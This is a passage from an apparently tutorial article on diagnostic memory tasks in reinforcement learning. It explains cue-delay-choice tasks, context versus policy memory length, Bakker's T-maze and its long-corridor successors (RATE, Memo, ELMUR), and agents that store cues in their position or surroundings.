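# Diagnostic memory tasks: measuring how far back a policy conditions on events

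## What it means for a policy to depend on an earlier event

A diagnostic memory task is a small artificial test of whether a trained agent's decisions depend on something it observed earlier. Researchers use such tasks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. The agent is usually a neural network. At each time step it receives an observation (such as an image or a short list of numbers), chooses an action and collects a numerical reward, which is very often zero. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to an end. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward in an episode.

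Suppose a screen shows an arrow pointing left or right at step 1. From step 2 to step 10 the screen is blank and two buttons, left and right, stay locked, so the agent can only wait. At step 11 a question mark appears, the buttons unlock, and the agent must press one. It earns 1 if the button matches the arrow and 0 if not. The arrow appeared ten steps before the press, and nothing on the screen at step 11 indicates which way it pointed.

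The question mark looks the same after either arrow, so the current observation lacks something the agent needs to act well. Tasks like this are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) say a task is partially observable when the full history of observations and actions in the episode so far predicts the next observation and reward better than the current observation and action do. Partial observability is common and often mild. A single frame of an Atari video game can show where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so researchers usually give the network four consecutive frames. In a diagnostic task the missing information lies further back, at a distance the experimenter sets.

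### Cue, delay and choice

The arrow is the cue, the early observation that determines which later action is correct. The ten steps are the delay, and the button press is the choice. Experimenters lengthen the delay, keep everything else as constant as they can, and look for the delay at which the score falls.

To test whether a policy depends on an earlier cue, the task's designers have to draw that cue at random in every episode. If the cue were an arrow that always pointed left, training would produce a policy that always presses left, which would score 100% without using the arrow. The answer would be stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same from one episode to the next. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) borrows two terms from psychology for this distinction. Declarative memory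 carries facts within a single episode, and procedural memory carries skills across episodes or environments. Drawing a new cue at random in each episode keeps the answer out of the weights. Each direction should also be equally likely, because if the arrow pointed left in 70% of episodes, a policy that always pressed left would score 70%.

A policy that sees only the current observation is memoryless; many papers call it Markovian. At the question mark it presses left with some probability *p*, and *p* has to be the same after either arrow. Its expected score is

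½ · *p* + ½ · (1 − *p*) = ½

whatever *p* is. That 50% is the chance level. With *k* equally likely cues and one matching button for each, it is 1/*k*.

The same arithmetic covers policies that do have memory. Write *p*(left | left arrow) for the probability of a left press after a left arrow, and likewise for the right arrow. The expected score is then

½ + ½ · [*p*(left | left arrow) − *p*(left | right arrow)].

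So in this simple case the score measures how strongly the press depends on the arrow. A score of 75% means that the arrow shifts the probability of a left press by 50 percentage points. A policy that presses the wrong button every time scores zero and depends on the arrow exactly as much as a perfect one does. The formula does not identify the route by which the arrow affects the press, and most of the difficulty with these tasks lies in identifying it.

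Twenty test episodes are too few because the score of a policy that guesses by coin flip has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so it could easily score 60% by chance. Over 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points. A published score of 75% may also be an average over several seeds (independent training runs of the same agent), half of them perfect and half at chance, in which case no single policy scores near 75%.

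### How an agent carries the cue forward

*MATE* (2026) gives the general form of an agent with memory. One network condenses the history into a finite list of numbers, another picks the action from that list and the current situation, and training adjusts both together. Designs differ mainly in how they condense the history.

The crudest method is to give the network a window of the last few observations as a single input, as in the four-frame version of Atari, so training needs nothing special. In the arrow task, the window must cover at least eleven steps to include the arrow at the moment of choice.

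A recurrent network carries forward a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the new observation and the previous list. To solve the arrow task, it must set some of those numbers according to the arrow, keep them nearly unchanged through nine blank screens, and use them when the question mark appears. Such networks are usually trained with backpropagation through time, which calculates how the output at step 11 should have differed, then passes that correction backwards through step 10, step 9 and so on to step 1 to compute how the weights should change. Practitioners commonly truncate this backward pass to save computation. If they stop it after five steps, no correction from the press reaches the step at which the network read the arrow.

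Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use attention. The network keeps a window of past steps, rates each one's relevance to the current step, and averages their contents, weighted by those ratings. For the arrow task, the network has to learn to put nearly all the weight on step 1 when the question mark is on screen. Because attention compares steps in pairs, doubling the window roughly quadruples the computation. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) gives this as the main reason Transformers serve as a short-term memory. One variant, Transformer-XL, eases this limit by caching its internal results from earlier steps and attending over the cache.

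How training data are divided also matters for agents with memory. A popular algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), runs the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. PPO can shuffle individual steps when the agent has no memory. For an agent with memory, *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each training batch must hold connected stretches of an episode, along with the memory state at the start of each stretch. Other agents learn offline, from recorded episodes. The Decision Transformer, for instance, learns to predict the recorded action from the steps before it and the reward still to come. Its standard training samples short snippets, and a snippet shorter than the delay never contains both the cue and the choice. Waide and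 Lieck, who added a longer-lasting memory to this design, trained on whole episodes for that reason.

Even with whole episodes, the learning signal in a recurrent network tends to fade. Going back from step 11 to step 1, it passes through ten transitions, and each one multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 35% of the signal survives ten steps and about 0.003% survives a hundred. If it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold over a hundred steps and training becomes erratic. These problems are known as vanishing and exploding gradients. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analyse both in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* and credit the detailed account of them to work from 1994. Capping the size of the signal deals fairly well with explosion. Vanishing is harder to prevent because, as *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term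 Dependencies* (2019) points out, the shrinking that weakens the signal is also a condition for storing information reliably, since it damps disturbances to the stored value.

A tutorial, *Understanding LSTM* (2019), puts the reach of a standard recurrent network at 5 to 10 steps, so the arrow task would be at the limit of that range. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks address this by adding a protected store that changes only when learned gates open it. The signal can pass back through this store with much less loss. Attention avoids the chain because the choice connects directly to the stored cue, but it has a milder version of the problem. An untrained Transformer spreads its attention weight roughly evenly, so with 1,000 stored steps the cue starts with about a thousandth of the total.

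Credit assignment, the problem of working out during learning which earlier actions led to a later reward, is a different difficulty that is easy to confuse with this one. In the arrow task it hardly arises for actions, because only one press counts and the reward follows at once. It would arise if the arrow were behind a shutter that the agent had to open at step 1. Opening the shutter would bring no immediate reward and would help only ten steps later, if the agent had already learned to use the arrow. An agent with a good enough memory might fail this version because it never learned in training that opening the shutter led to the reward. Waide and Lieck distinguish asking which actions matter for the current reward from asking which observations matter for the current decision. Cherepanov and colleagues treat both as one ability to link distant events, whereas Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues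 (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a separate length for each.

### Context length and policy memory length

This field relies mostly on two definitions from Ni and colleagues. Let *h*(*i* : *t*) be the observations from step *i* to step *t*, together with the actions taken between them.

A policy's context length is the number *K* of recent steps, including the current one, that it receives to choose its action. At step *t*, it receives *h*(*t* − *K* + 1 : *t*).

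The policy memory length is the smallest number *n* such that the last *n* steps already fix the action probabilities:

π(*a* | *h*(1 : *t*)) = π(*a* | *h*(*t* − *n* + 1 : *t*)) for every step *t* and every history,

where π(*a* | …) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a*. Anything that happened earlier makes no difference.

A policy that solves the arrow task makes its choice at *t* = 11. The last *n* steps begin at step 12 − *n*, so they include the arrow, at step 1, only when *n* reaches 11. The last ten steps contain nine blanks, a question mark and enforced waiting, which are the same after either arrow. The policy's memory length is therefore 11, one more than the delay.

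Recurrent networks cause a disagreement over counting. Ni and colleagues give them an unlimited context length, on the grounds that a hidden state can in principle reflect any earlier step. Cherepanov and colleagues count only the steps the network processes directly, which makes it 1, and treat whatever the hidden state adds as a separate memory mechanism. The narrower count has the advantage of keeping input and storage apart, and on that count some policies for the arrow task compare like this:

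| Policy | Context length | Policy memory length | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses left at every question mark | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The same rule in a Transformer with a long window | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Any rule on a ten-step window | 10 | at most 10 | 50% |
| Eleven-step window, presses the side the arrow showed | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Recurrent network with the arrow in its hidden state | 1 | 11 | 100% |

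The Transformer in the second row uses far less input than it receives, and it fails, but a policy can succeed while using almost none of its input. If the question mark moves to step 1,000, the buttons are unlocked during the wait, and early presses bring no reward or penalty, an agent that sees a left arrow can press left at once and repeat its previous press at every later step. A Transformer that follows this policy, with a 1,000-step window that includes its own past actions, receives the entire episode and scores 100%. Its policy memory length is still only 2, because each press preserves the cue for the next step.

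This loophole exists in published tasks. Ni and colleagues point it out in Repeat First, a card task with episodes that run to 831 steps. An optimal policy can solve the task with a memory length of 2. Designers can close the loophole by locking the buttons, or by penalizing early presses, as Waide and Lieck do in their test environment. Other tasks need only two steps of memory even without a loophole. The survey of tasks by Ni and colleagues also includes simulated robots with hidden velocities, where episodes last 1,000 steps but two successive positions are enough to recover the velocity.

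### What the task requires, what the network could use, what the policy does use

A long episode, a long window and a good score are each easy to mistake for a long memory. They bear on separate questions.

The memory a task requires is the shortest policy memory length among its optimal policies. In the arrow task this is 11 with locked buttons and 2 with unlocked ones, although the reward depends on the arrow at step 1 in both versions. The reward has its own memory length, which can differ from the policy's. Ni and colleagues worked out such lengths by hand from each task's rules, and they note that no existing program does this for an arbitrary task. Tao and colleagues suggest a coarser but easier experimental check, which is to train agents that differ only in how much of the true state they observe. If the better-informed agents score higher, there is room for memory to help. If they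 don't, a memory network's good result needs another explanation. Tao and colleagues found such a result in simulated walking tasks, where recurrent agents that saw only positions outscored memoryless agents that saw the full state. Using memory to recover the missing velocities can't fully explain this, since the memoryless agents observed the velocities directly.

What the network could use depends on its architecture. A policy that sees only the last ten steps cannot use the arrow, however long it trains. Waide and Lieck ran nearly this test, with a two-way cue, a five-step wait and a context length of five. A wrong answer scored −1, so guessing averages −0.5 and a perfect policy gets 0. The ordinary Decision Transformer ended at about −0.5. Their own version, which also stores information by adjusting some of its weights during the episode, reached 0. Both averages come from 25 test episodes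 across five seeds, at a single very short delay, so they show little more than that the extra store can carry one bit past the window. A recurrent architecture has no such cut-off, and its memory is limited by the size of the hidden state and by what the network learns in training.

How a trained policy uses its history depends on its particular weights, and cannot be determined from the task's rules or the width of the window. In robot imitation learning, a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Leading robot policies act on the current camera frame and perhaps one recent one, according to *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), largely because policies with longer inputs are hard to train. *BPP* (2026) reports that networks given a longer history tend to rely on patterns that happen to hold in the demonstrations, or learn to continue their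 own past movements and ignore the current scene. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports the opposite failure, in which modern policies of one common type make surprisingly little use of past actions, even when given long observation histories. More demonstrations help substantially, and the number a policy needs varies with its architecture and the difficulty of the movement. Two copies of the same network, with the same window and task, can therefore end up with different policy memory lengths because one was trained on more data.

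## Bakker's T-maze and its longer successors

In the arrow task the agent only waits during the delay, but in a T-maze it has to walk, which adds new ways to fail. In *Reinforcement Learning Memory* (2001), Bakker placed an agent at one end of a corridor that leads to a T-junction. A "road sign" on the starting square shows whether the goal is north or south of the junction. From the next square on, the agent can see neither the sign nor the goal. Researchers still use variants of this maze, and their corridors have grown from 70 steps to a million, although the longest ones are a weaker test of memory than their length suggests.

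### The task and the three agents

The goal is north or south of the junction, at random in each episode. The agent moves north, east, south or west, one square at a time, and observes three digits. On the starting square these are 011 or 110, depending on where the goal is. They are 101 on every corridor square and 010 at the junction. A correct turn at the junction gives a reward of 4, a wrong one gives −0.1, and either ends the episode. Standing still, which includes walking into a wall, also gives −0.1.

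In a corridor of length *N*, an agent that walks straight to the junction must remember the sign for *N* steps. The corridor is one square wide, so the agent can't record the sign by keeping to one side. Bakker used ten lengths between 5 and 70 and trained each agent ten times at each length.

A run counted as a success if the agent learned to turn correctly over 80% of the time while still choosing its actions partly at random. By the formula for the arrow task, a score of 80% means the sign shifts the probability of a given turn by at least 60 percentage points. Bakker found that such an agent turned correctly every time once it always took the action it rated highest.

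Three agents used the same learning algorithm and exploration method, and differed only in their memory. The first was an LSTM network with 12 ordinary hidden units and three memory cells. The second was an Elman network, a plain recurrent network without the LSTM's protected memory cells, with 16 hidden units. The third used a lookup table instead of a network. Its observation included one additional "memory bit", exactly as much memory as the task requires, which the agent could switch on or off with an action.

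All ten LSTM runs succeeded at every corridor length up to 50, and the number of successful runs fell gradually between 50 and 70. The other two agents failed at much shorter lengths and learned more slowly where they succeeded. Ten runs is a small sample, since a method that works in only 75% of runs would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

The memory-bit table did worst, although it had enough storage for the task, so it must have failed to learn when to set the bit. Bakker attributes this to the agent never computing, as the two networks do, how its performance depends on past events. It therefore has little information about which earlier action to change. The Elman network does compute this dependence, but the signal fades within a few steps.

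### Noise, and a cue that must last indefinitely

Bakker then made the corridor noisy by replacing the observation 101 with *a*0*b*, where *a* and *b* are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn anew at every step. The noise reduced the table's performance most, even though Bakker sorted each number into one of three ranges for it. The two recurrent networks were hardly affected, and the LSTM again handled the longest delays.

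The coding may be part of the reason. The middle digit is 1 on the starting square and at the junction, and 0 everywhere in between, so the random numbers in the corridor never produce an observation that matches the sign. A network can shut out all of the noise by letting new information into its memory only when the middle digit is 1.

In the last of Bakker's tasks, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright. In mode A, action 1 pushes left and action 2 pushes right, and in mode B the actions are swapped. One input shows the mode for the first 50 steps and then drops to zero. The agent also has to estimate the speeds of the cart and the pole, which it can't observe. Its only reward is −1 when the pole tips past 12 degrees or the cart hits the end of the track.

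In ten runs, the Elman network never learned to balance the pole beyond those first 50 steps. The LSTM learned to balance it indefinitely in both modes in 2 of 10 runs, after an average of 6.25 million training steps. In the other eight, it kept the pole up for hundreds or thousands of steps in both modes, and most of these agents were optimal in one mode and somewhat worse in the other. Counting only optimal runs would give an 80% failure rate, even though the agents in those eight runs were still using the mode long after it had disappeared.

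Bakker takes this as evidence that the network remembered the mode. But a given action moves the cart one way in mode A and the opposite way in mode B, so a network that tracked its own recent pushes could instead work out the mode from the cart's response. Bakker reports no test that would rule this out.

### Getting to the junction

The decline between 50 and 70 steps looks like forgetting, but a longer corridor is also harder to cross. Suppose an untrained agent picks each of its four actions with equal probability. From the starting square only east moves it, so leaving takes four steps on average. Let *h*(*k*) be the expected number of steps from square *k* to the next square east. From any square after the first, one action in four moves the agent forward, two leave it where it is, and one sends it back. This gives

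*h*(*k*) = 1 + ½ · *h*(*k*) + ¼ · [*h*(*k* − 1) + *h*(*k*)],

which simplifies to *h*(*k*) = *h*(*k* − 1) + 4. The successive squares therefore take 4, 8, 12 and so on, and the *N* squares up to the junction take

4 · (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = 2*N*(*N* + 1)

steps on average. That is 60 steps for *N* = 5 and 9,940 for *N* = 70. Along the way the agent stands still about 5,000 times, which costs it about 500 in reward, against the 4 it can earn at the end.

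Perfect memory would not help the agent cross the corridor any faster, because it has not yet learned that going east is worthwhile. If it never learns this, it fails at *N* = 70, and on a plot of success against corridor length the failure looks the same as forgetting.

Wandering also makes the sign harder to learn about. The agent strays back to the start and sees the sign again many times, but by the time it first reaches the junction, it last saw the sign about 3,270 steps earlier on average. In many memory tasks the agent meets short delays first and can build on them. Bakker points out that here the earliest delays are the longest and vary most between episodes. The delay falls to *N* only after the agent learns to walk straight.

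This creates a conflict over exploration, the deliberate randomness with which a learning agent tries out actions. The agent needs a lot of exploration at the junction, to discover which turn is rewarded after each sign, but almost none in the corridor. An agent that goes east with probability 0.99 at each step crosses 70 squares without a wrong move in about half its episodes. With probability 0.9, it does so in about one episode in 1,600.

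Bakker therefore set the amount of randomness separately for each observation. A second network, with no memory, learned to predict how wrong the agent's estimates of future reward would be at the current observation and shortly after it. The larger the predicted error, the more randomly the agent acted. The errors shrink in the corridor as the agent learns to walk down it, but they stay large at the junction until the agent takes the sign into account, because the same turn earns a reward of 4 in some episodes and −0.1 in others. Bakker calls this directed exploration crucial in the T-maze. All three agents used it, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show how well any of them would have done without it. The pole task did not need directed exploration, because even a clumsy policy there constantly receives informative rewards.

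Later designers found other ways to get the agent down the corridor. Ni and colleagues penalize it for falling behind, and several of the systems below learn from recordings of a player that already knows how to solve the task.

### Holding one of two values

An agent that walks straight still has to remember the sign. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this in terms of stable states. A stable state is a setting of the hidden numbers that the network settles into and keeps while its input stays the same. The input is constant in Bakker's noise-free corridor, where the agent observes 101 on every square.

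A network with a single hidden number *h* is enough to show the idea. At each step it computes

*h*′ = tanh(*w* · *h*),

where *w* is a learned weight and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Let the sign make *h* positive for north and negative for south, and let the corridor add nothing. With *w* = 0.99, each step keeps at most 99% of the previous value, and after 500 steps less than 0.7% of the trace remains. The only stable state is zero, and both signs end up there.

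With *w* = 1.5, however, any positive starting value settles at about +0.86 and any negative one at about −0.86. A weak trace of 0.1 grows to 0.85 within ten steps, then stays near that value whether the corridor has 50 squares left or 50,000. The unit has one stable state when *w* is below 1 and two when it is above 1.

The hidden state of a real network contains many numbers, so Lambrechts and colleagues count stable states by experiment. They start the network from hidden states it reached after different inputs, feed it one constant input for a long period, and count the distinct end states that remain. Before training, most standard recurrent networks had only one end state. On tasks that require long memory, the networks started to learn only once the number of end states rose.

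This is a correlation, and the extra stable states could be a by-product of learning. The warm-up procedure tests the link more directly. Before the network is trained on any rewards or correct answers, its weights are adjusted to increase the number of stable states that different inputs lead to. Lambrechts and colleagues report that this greatly improved learning for several types of recurrent network, on a set of benchmarks that includes a version of Bakker's maze. It sometimes reduced precision, because a network that settles into a few fixed values can store a category such as "north" well but is poor at storing a measurement to two decimal places. To address this, they ran two sets of recurrent units side by side and warmed up only one of them.

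The one-unit network also shows the size of the trade-off between storing information reliably and preserving the learning signal. Near +0.86, a small disturbance shrinks to about 39% of its size at each step. The learning signal shrinks by the same factor at each step back in time, so less than 0.01% of it remains after ten steps.

### From 900 steps to a million

Recent work on long corridors mostly uses Transformers with added memory, and often trains on one corridor length and tests on another. The meaning of a success rate on a long corridor therefore depends on whether the policy was trained at that length or only tested at it.

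*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) presents a model called RATE. It cuts an episode into segments and passes a small set of memory vectors from each segment to the next. A learned filter, the "memory retention valve", controls how much of this memory each segment can overwrite. RATE learns by copying successful episodes from a scripted player that is given the goal's location, so RATE never has to find the junction by chance. Copying brings a different difficulty, because each recording contains hundreds of steps along the corridor and only one turn. Training on gradually longer corridors, which was meant to ease this imbalance, slightly worsened RATE's results on long corridors.

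The corridor used to test RATE differs a little from Bakker's. Each observation has a separate entry for the cue, which is zero after the first step, a flag that marks the junction, and a number that varies at random. After training on corridors of up to 900 steps, RATE succeeded every time at those lengths and still did well at 9,600. The ordinary Decision Transformer's success rate fell to about 50% on corridors longer than its window, where it always made the same turn regardless of the cue.

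Cherepanov and colleagues also checked where RATE kept the cue. When they replaced its memory vectors with random numbers, the agent still walked to the junction but turned correctly only half the time. This is good evidence that the cue was in those vectors.

Corridor length also affects RATE, especially without its filter. With an effective training context of 150 steps and no filter, success fell from 100% at 150 steps to 66% at 360 and 61% at 900. With the filter, it was 95% at 360 and 90% at 900. The team attributes this to the unfiltered network, which keeps updating its memory in the middle of the corridor, where there is nothing new to store, and gradually loses the cue. In the terms used above, the unfiltered memory does not have two properly stable states.

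An LSTM in the same study gives the clearest example of a network that never learned to use the cue, rather than one that forgot it. Trained by imitation on corridors of up to 150 steps, it solved the task and carried the cue through longer corridors too. When it was trained on 600 steps or more, it scored about 50% at every test length, including the short ones, so forgetting over a long corridor can't explain the failure. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest vanishing gradients or limited capacity as the cause. Capacity seems less likely, because the same kind of network stored the same single bit after training on shorter corridors.

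In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) return to learning by trial and error, with a corridor of 2,000 steps. The agent can only move forward until it reaches the junction, so it can't wander. Memo writes a short summary at the end of each segment and keeps them all, so at the junction it can attend directly to the summary that contains the cue. Gupta and colleagues compared it with a version that rewrites a fixed-size memory after every segment, where the learning signal has to pass back through every rewrite. That version needed ten times as much training to first reach full reward, and it never held that level for three consecutive checkpoints. Since it did reach full reward, it could carry the cue for 2,000 steps, but it had difficulty learning to do so and keeping what it had learned. The paper mentions 10,000 steps as an example of a possible corridor length, but it gives learning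 curves only for 2,000 and reports no test at any other length.

The million-step result comes from *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025). ELMUR is a Transformer with a few memory slots in each layer. At the end of each segment, it blends new content into the slot that has gone longest without an update. It too learned by copying a scripted player. Training episodes were 30 steps long, split into three segments of ten, and the agent then succeeded in 100% of test episodes in corridors of up to a million steps. In a second series, training lengths ranged from 9 to 900 steps and test lengths from 9 to 9,600, and the agent scored 100% for every combination tested.

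| Agent | How it learned | Longest training corridor | Longest test corridor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker's LSTM | Trial and error | 70 | 70 (same as training) | All 10 runs succeed up to 50, fewer beyond |
| RATE | Copying | 900 | 9,600 | 100% up to 900, still high at 9,600 |
| Memo | Trial and error, forward moves only | 2,000 | No separate test | Reaches full reward |
| ELMUR | Copying | 30 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

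ELMUR's figure is less a matter of retention than it looks, as the paper's own formula for forgetting indicates. For the T-maze, Cherepanov and colleagues list two slots per layer, segments of ten steps and a blend of 5% new content to 95% old. Each slot therefore changes once every 20 steps and loses 5% of its earlier content each time. The half-life is

2 · 10 · ln 2 / (−ln 0.95) ≈ 270 steps.

Each slot receives 50,000 updates over a million steps, which leave no measurable trace of the original entry. The paper describes its formula as a conservative lower bound and says that memory often lasts much longer in practice. If the listed settings apply to the million-step run, the most likely explanation is that the network keeps renewing the cue by reading it from its slots and writing it back at the next update. This loop is also a stable state, but one spread over a cycle of segments rather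 than held in a single number.

It is less clear how ELMUR learned to write the cue. During training, gradients don't cross segment boundaries, so no correction from the junction reaches the segment where the agent saw the cue. Presumably the network learned to read whatever trace its write step happened to leave in the slots.

### What a record length measures

Once a network has settled into one of two stable states, and every corridor square looks the same, further steps leave its state unchanged. The one-unit network with *w* = 1.5 is at +0.86 after both 50 steps and a million. Longer tests are still useful for checking that the state is stable, since RATE without its filter passed at 150 steps and failed at 360. Once stability is established, the record length depends mainly on how long the experimenters let the agent walk.

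Training on a long corridor, unlike only testing on one, requires the learning signal to span the corridor too. This makes Memo's 2,000 steps and ELMUR's million hard to rank, because Memo learned from the reward at the end of a long corridor, while ELMUR learned on corridors of 30 steps and then repeated the learned behavior on longer ones.

ELMUR's scores on another task show that corridor length has little to do with difficulty in general. The design got a perfect score after a million steps of corridor, but did no better than guessing on one version of a simulated robot task with a delay of a few steps. In that task, the agent sees a coloured cube, the cube disappears, and the agent must then pick out the same colour from several cubes. It succeeded in 89% of episodes with three colours, 19% with five and 23% with nine. Random choice among five cubes would succeed 20% of the time. Cherepanov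 and colleagues describe its performance as stable when the number of colours grows, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 89% to 19%. The agent works from camera images and has to control an arm, so these failures may have little to do with memory.

Disturbances that can overwrite the cue make length matter again. The one-unit network at +0.86 withstands small pushes, but a single opposing input larger than about 1.29 drives it below zero, after which it settles at −0.86. A constant opposing input of only about 0.21 will also do it, given enough steps. Suppose random noise flips the unit once in 1,000 steps on average, in either direction. After *L* steps the probability that it still holds the right sign is

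½ + ½ · (1 − 0.002)^*L*,

which is 95% for 50 steps, 68% for 500 and practically 50% for 5,000. In such a corridor each extra step is a further chance to lose the cue, and a longer corridor is a harder test.

Whether noise has this effect depends on whether the network can distinguish it from the cue. Bakker's random digits never appeared in the middle position, and RATE's corridor puts its random number in a channel that never carries the cue, so a network can learn to ignore both. A corridor that occasionally showed the wrong road sign would be harder, because the agent would have to remember the first sign and ignore later ones that look like genuine cues.

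## The road-sign task: storing the cue in position or surroundings

In a corridor wider than Bakker's, which is one square wide, an agent can move to the cued side and stay there. At the junction, it can then choose the correct turn from its position, without remembering the sign. Psychologists observed this problem in animals decades before Bakker's maze.

### Animals that kept facing the answer

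In *The delayed reaction in animals and children* (Hunter, 1913), each animal first learned to find food in whichever of three boxes was lit. Hunter then held the animal in place while one box was lit, switched off the light, waited, and released the animal. An animal that guessed would find the right box a third of the time.

| Subject | Longest delay | Kept the body turned towards the box? |
|---|---|---|
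| Rats | 10 seconds | In every correct trial |
| Dogs | 5 minutes | In every correct trial |
| Raccoons | 25 seconds | In most correct trials |
| Children | 25 minutes | Not needed |

A rat or dog that lost its position even for a moment might enter any of the three boxes. Some raccoons still chose correctly after turning away, and loud noises during the delay did not disturb them. The children could play during the delay, perhaps because they could tell themselves which box to go to. The raccoons' success is harder to explain, but they may have followed warmth or a smell from the box, neither of which Hunter fully controlled.

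The dogs' longest delay was 12 times the raccoons', but only the raccoons could sometimes succeed without holding a posture. A rat's or dog's longest delay measures how long the animal can keep still, which depends on things like noise and insect bites.

Hunter's evidence on posture came mainly from watching the animals, and a distraction that made an animal move may also have made it forget the cue. Deliberately breaking the posture is more informative. *Comparative behavior of primates. III. Complicated delayed reaction tests on primates* describes tests in which the experimenter disoriented and distracted the animals during the delay. These primates did not depend on the direction their bodies faced.

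### A robot that follows the wall

In the robot version, a small wheeled robot drives along a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and some time later reaches a T-junction, where it must turn towards the side the light was on. Rylatt and Czarnecki called this the road sign problem. Several groups, including theirs and Jakobi's, studied such tasks around 2000, mostly with ordinary recurrent networks.

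The controller in Ziemke and Thieme (2002), *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, makes it easy to see when the robot is using internal memory. A single layer of weights connects the robot's eight distance sensors and two light sensors to its two motors. A second network can replace all of these weights at once, but only when a "decision unit" switches on. While that unit stays off, the motors depend only on the current sensor readings, so the policy is memoryless.

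The weights came from simulated evolution. In each of 1,000 generations, the computer tested 100 controllers and copied the better ones with random changes. A controller's score was the number of mazes it solved, up to 20, before it touched a wall, entered a dead end or took more than 400 steps. The simulator added noise to the sensors and motors, and varied the robot's starting position and the light's location.

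In the basic task, the decision unit of the evolved controller never switched on. The robot solved the task anyway. After a light on the left it followed the left wall all the way to the goal, and after a light on the right it drove on until it faced the far wall of the junction, then turned right. Ziemke and Thieme don't spell out how the light brought the robot to the wall, but a simple set of rules would do it:

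1. If there is a light on the left, steer left.
2. If a wall is close on the left, drive along it.
3. If the corner where that wall ends is close on the left, turn left around it.
4. If a wall is straight ahead, turn right.
5. Otherwise, drive straight on.

Each rule uses only what the robot senses at that moment. The earlier proof that a memoryless policy scores 50% applies only when the observation at the moment of choice is the same after either cue. Here the robot senses a corner beside it after one cue and a wall ahead after the other.

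The length of the corridor hardly affects such a robot. If motor noise pushes it away from the wall, the distance sensors bring it back, much as a network with two stable states pulls its hidden number back to +0.86. Without this correction, position would be a poor way to store the cue. Suppose a robot drives 3 cm left of the centre line with no wall to guide it, and random errors shift it sideways by about 0.2 cm at each step. After 225 steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the robot has an 84% chance of still being left of centre. After 900 steps, that chance falls to 69%.

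### Mixtures of internal and external storage

Ziemke and Thieme also evolved controllers for five harder mazes, and report that the robots reliably reached the goal in all of them. Several of these robots relied on both weight changes and their surroundings.

In one maze the robot had to turn away from the side where a light had appeared. After a light on the left, the evolved robot kept its original weights, drove straight to the far wall and turned right. After a light on the right, the decision unit switched on within a few steps, and the new weights made the robot follow the left wall. The weights therefore stored the cue internally, although the task doesn't require this. A memoryless robot could steer away from the light and follow the opposite wall.

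Another maze had two lights before the first of two junctions, and each light indicated one turn. If either light was on the left, the robot switched to weights that made it veer slightly to the right, so it crossed the corridor diagonally. The angle at which it reached the far wall depended on where it had started veering, and so on which light had triggered it. The robot thus used its weights to store that a light had been on the left, and its path to store which one.

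When the second light had the reverse meaning, some robots turned around partway along the corridor. If the first light was on the right and the second on the left, this turn brought the first light back into view. The robot sensed that light again, and the combination of light and nearby wall triggered the new weights. Measuring the delay from the robot's first pass would therefore overestimate how long it had to retain the cue.

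In three of the four combinations of lights in this last maze, the lights did not trigger the change of weights directly. When the first light was on the left, for example, it made the robot turn, and facing a wall after the turn triggered the change. Ziemke and Thieme conclude that the weights anticipate the robot's coming behaviour and do not represent the past light in the usual sense. They traced individual successful robots, which shows that these mechanisms work but not how often evolution produces each one.

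### Artifacts: a formal version

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize this kind of storage mathematically in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later finds the folded page, she knows she once saw it unfolded.

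Their main theorem says that an agent can drop an observation from its history without losing any information about what comes next, if an artifact already implies it. The theorem uses mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Let *H* be a history that contains an artifact and the earlier observation it implies, and let *H*′ be the same history without that earlier observation. Then

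I(next observation; *H*) = I(next observation; *H*′).

The proof splits the left side into two parts:

I(next; *H*) = I(next; *H*′) + I(next; dropped observation | *H*′).

The last term is the information the dropped observation adds beyond *H*′. It is zero because the artifact is still in *H*′ and determines what was dropped. With *k* artifacts that each imply a different observation, an agent can drop those *k* observations.

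The proof uses a somewhat stronger condition than the definition, that the artifact also determines when the earlier observation occurred. A folded corner that could date from any earlier evening doesn't meet this condition. A robot beside the left wall at the junction doesn't quite meet it, since motor noise could have pushed it there without any light. The theorem shows only that the dropped observation is redundant, not whether an agent will learn to use the artifact.

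### Agents with and without a visible trail

Martin and colleagues tested whether agents use artifacts by training them to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent sees the cells around it but not the walls, the goal or its own position. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. Some versions have a path drawn on the floor, and the control version has none.

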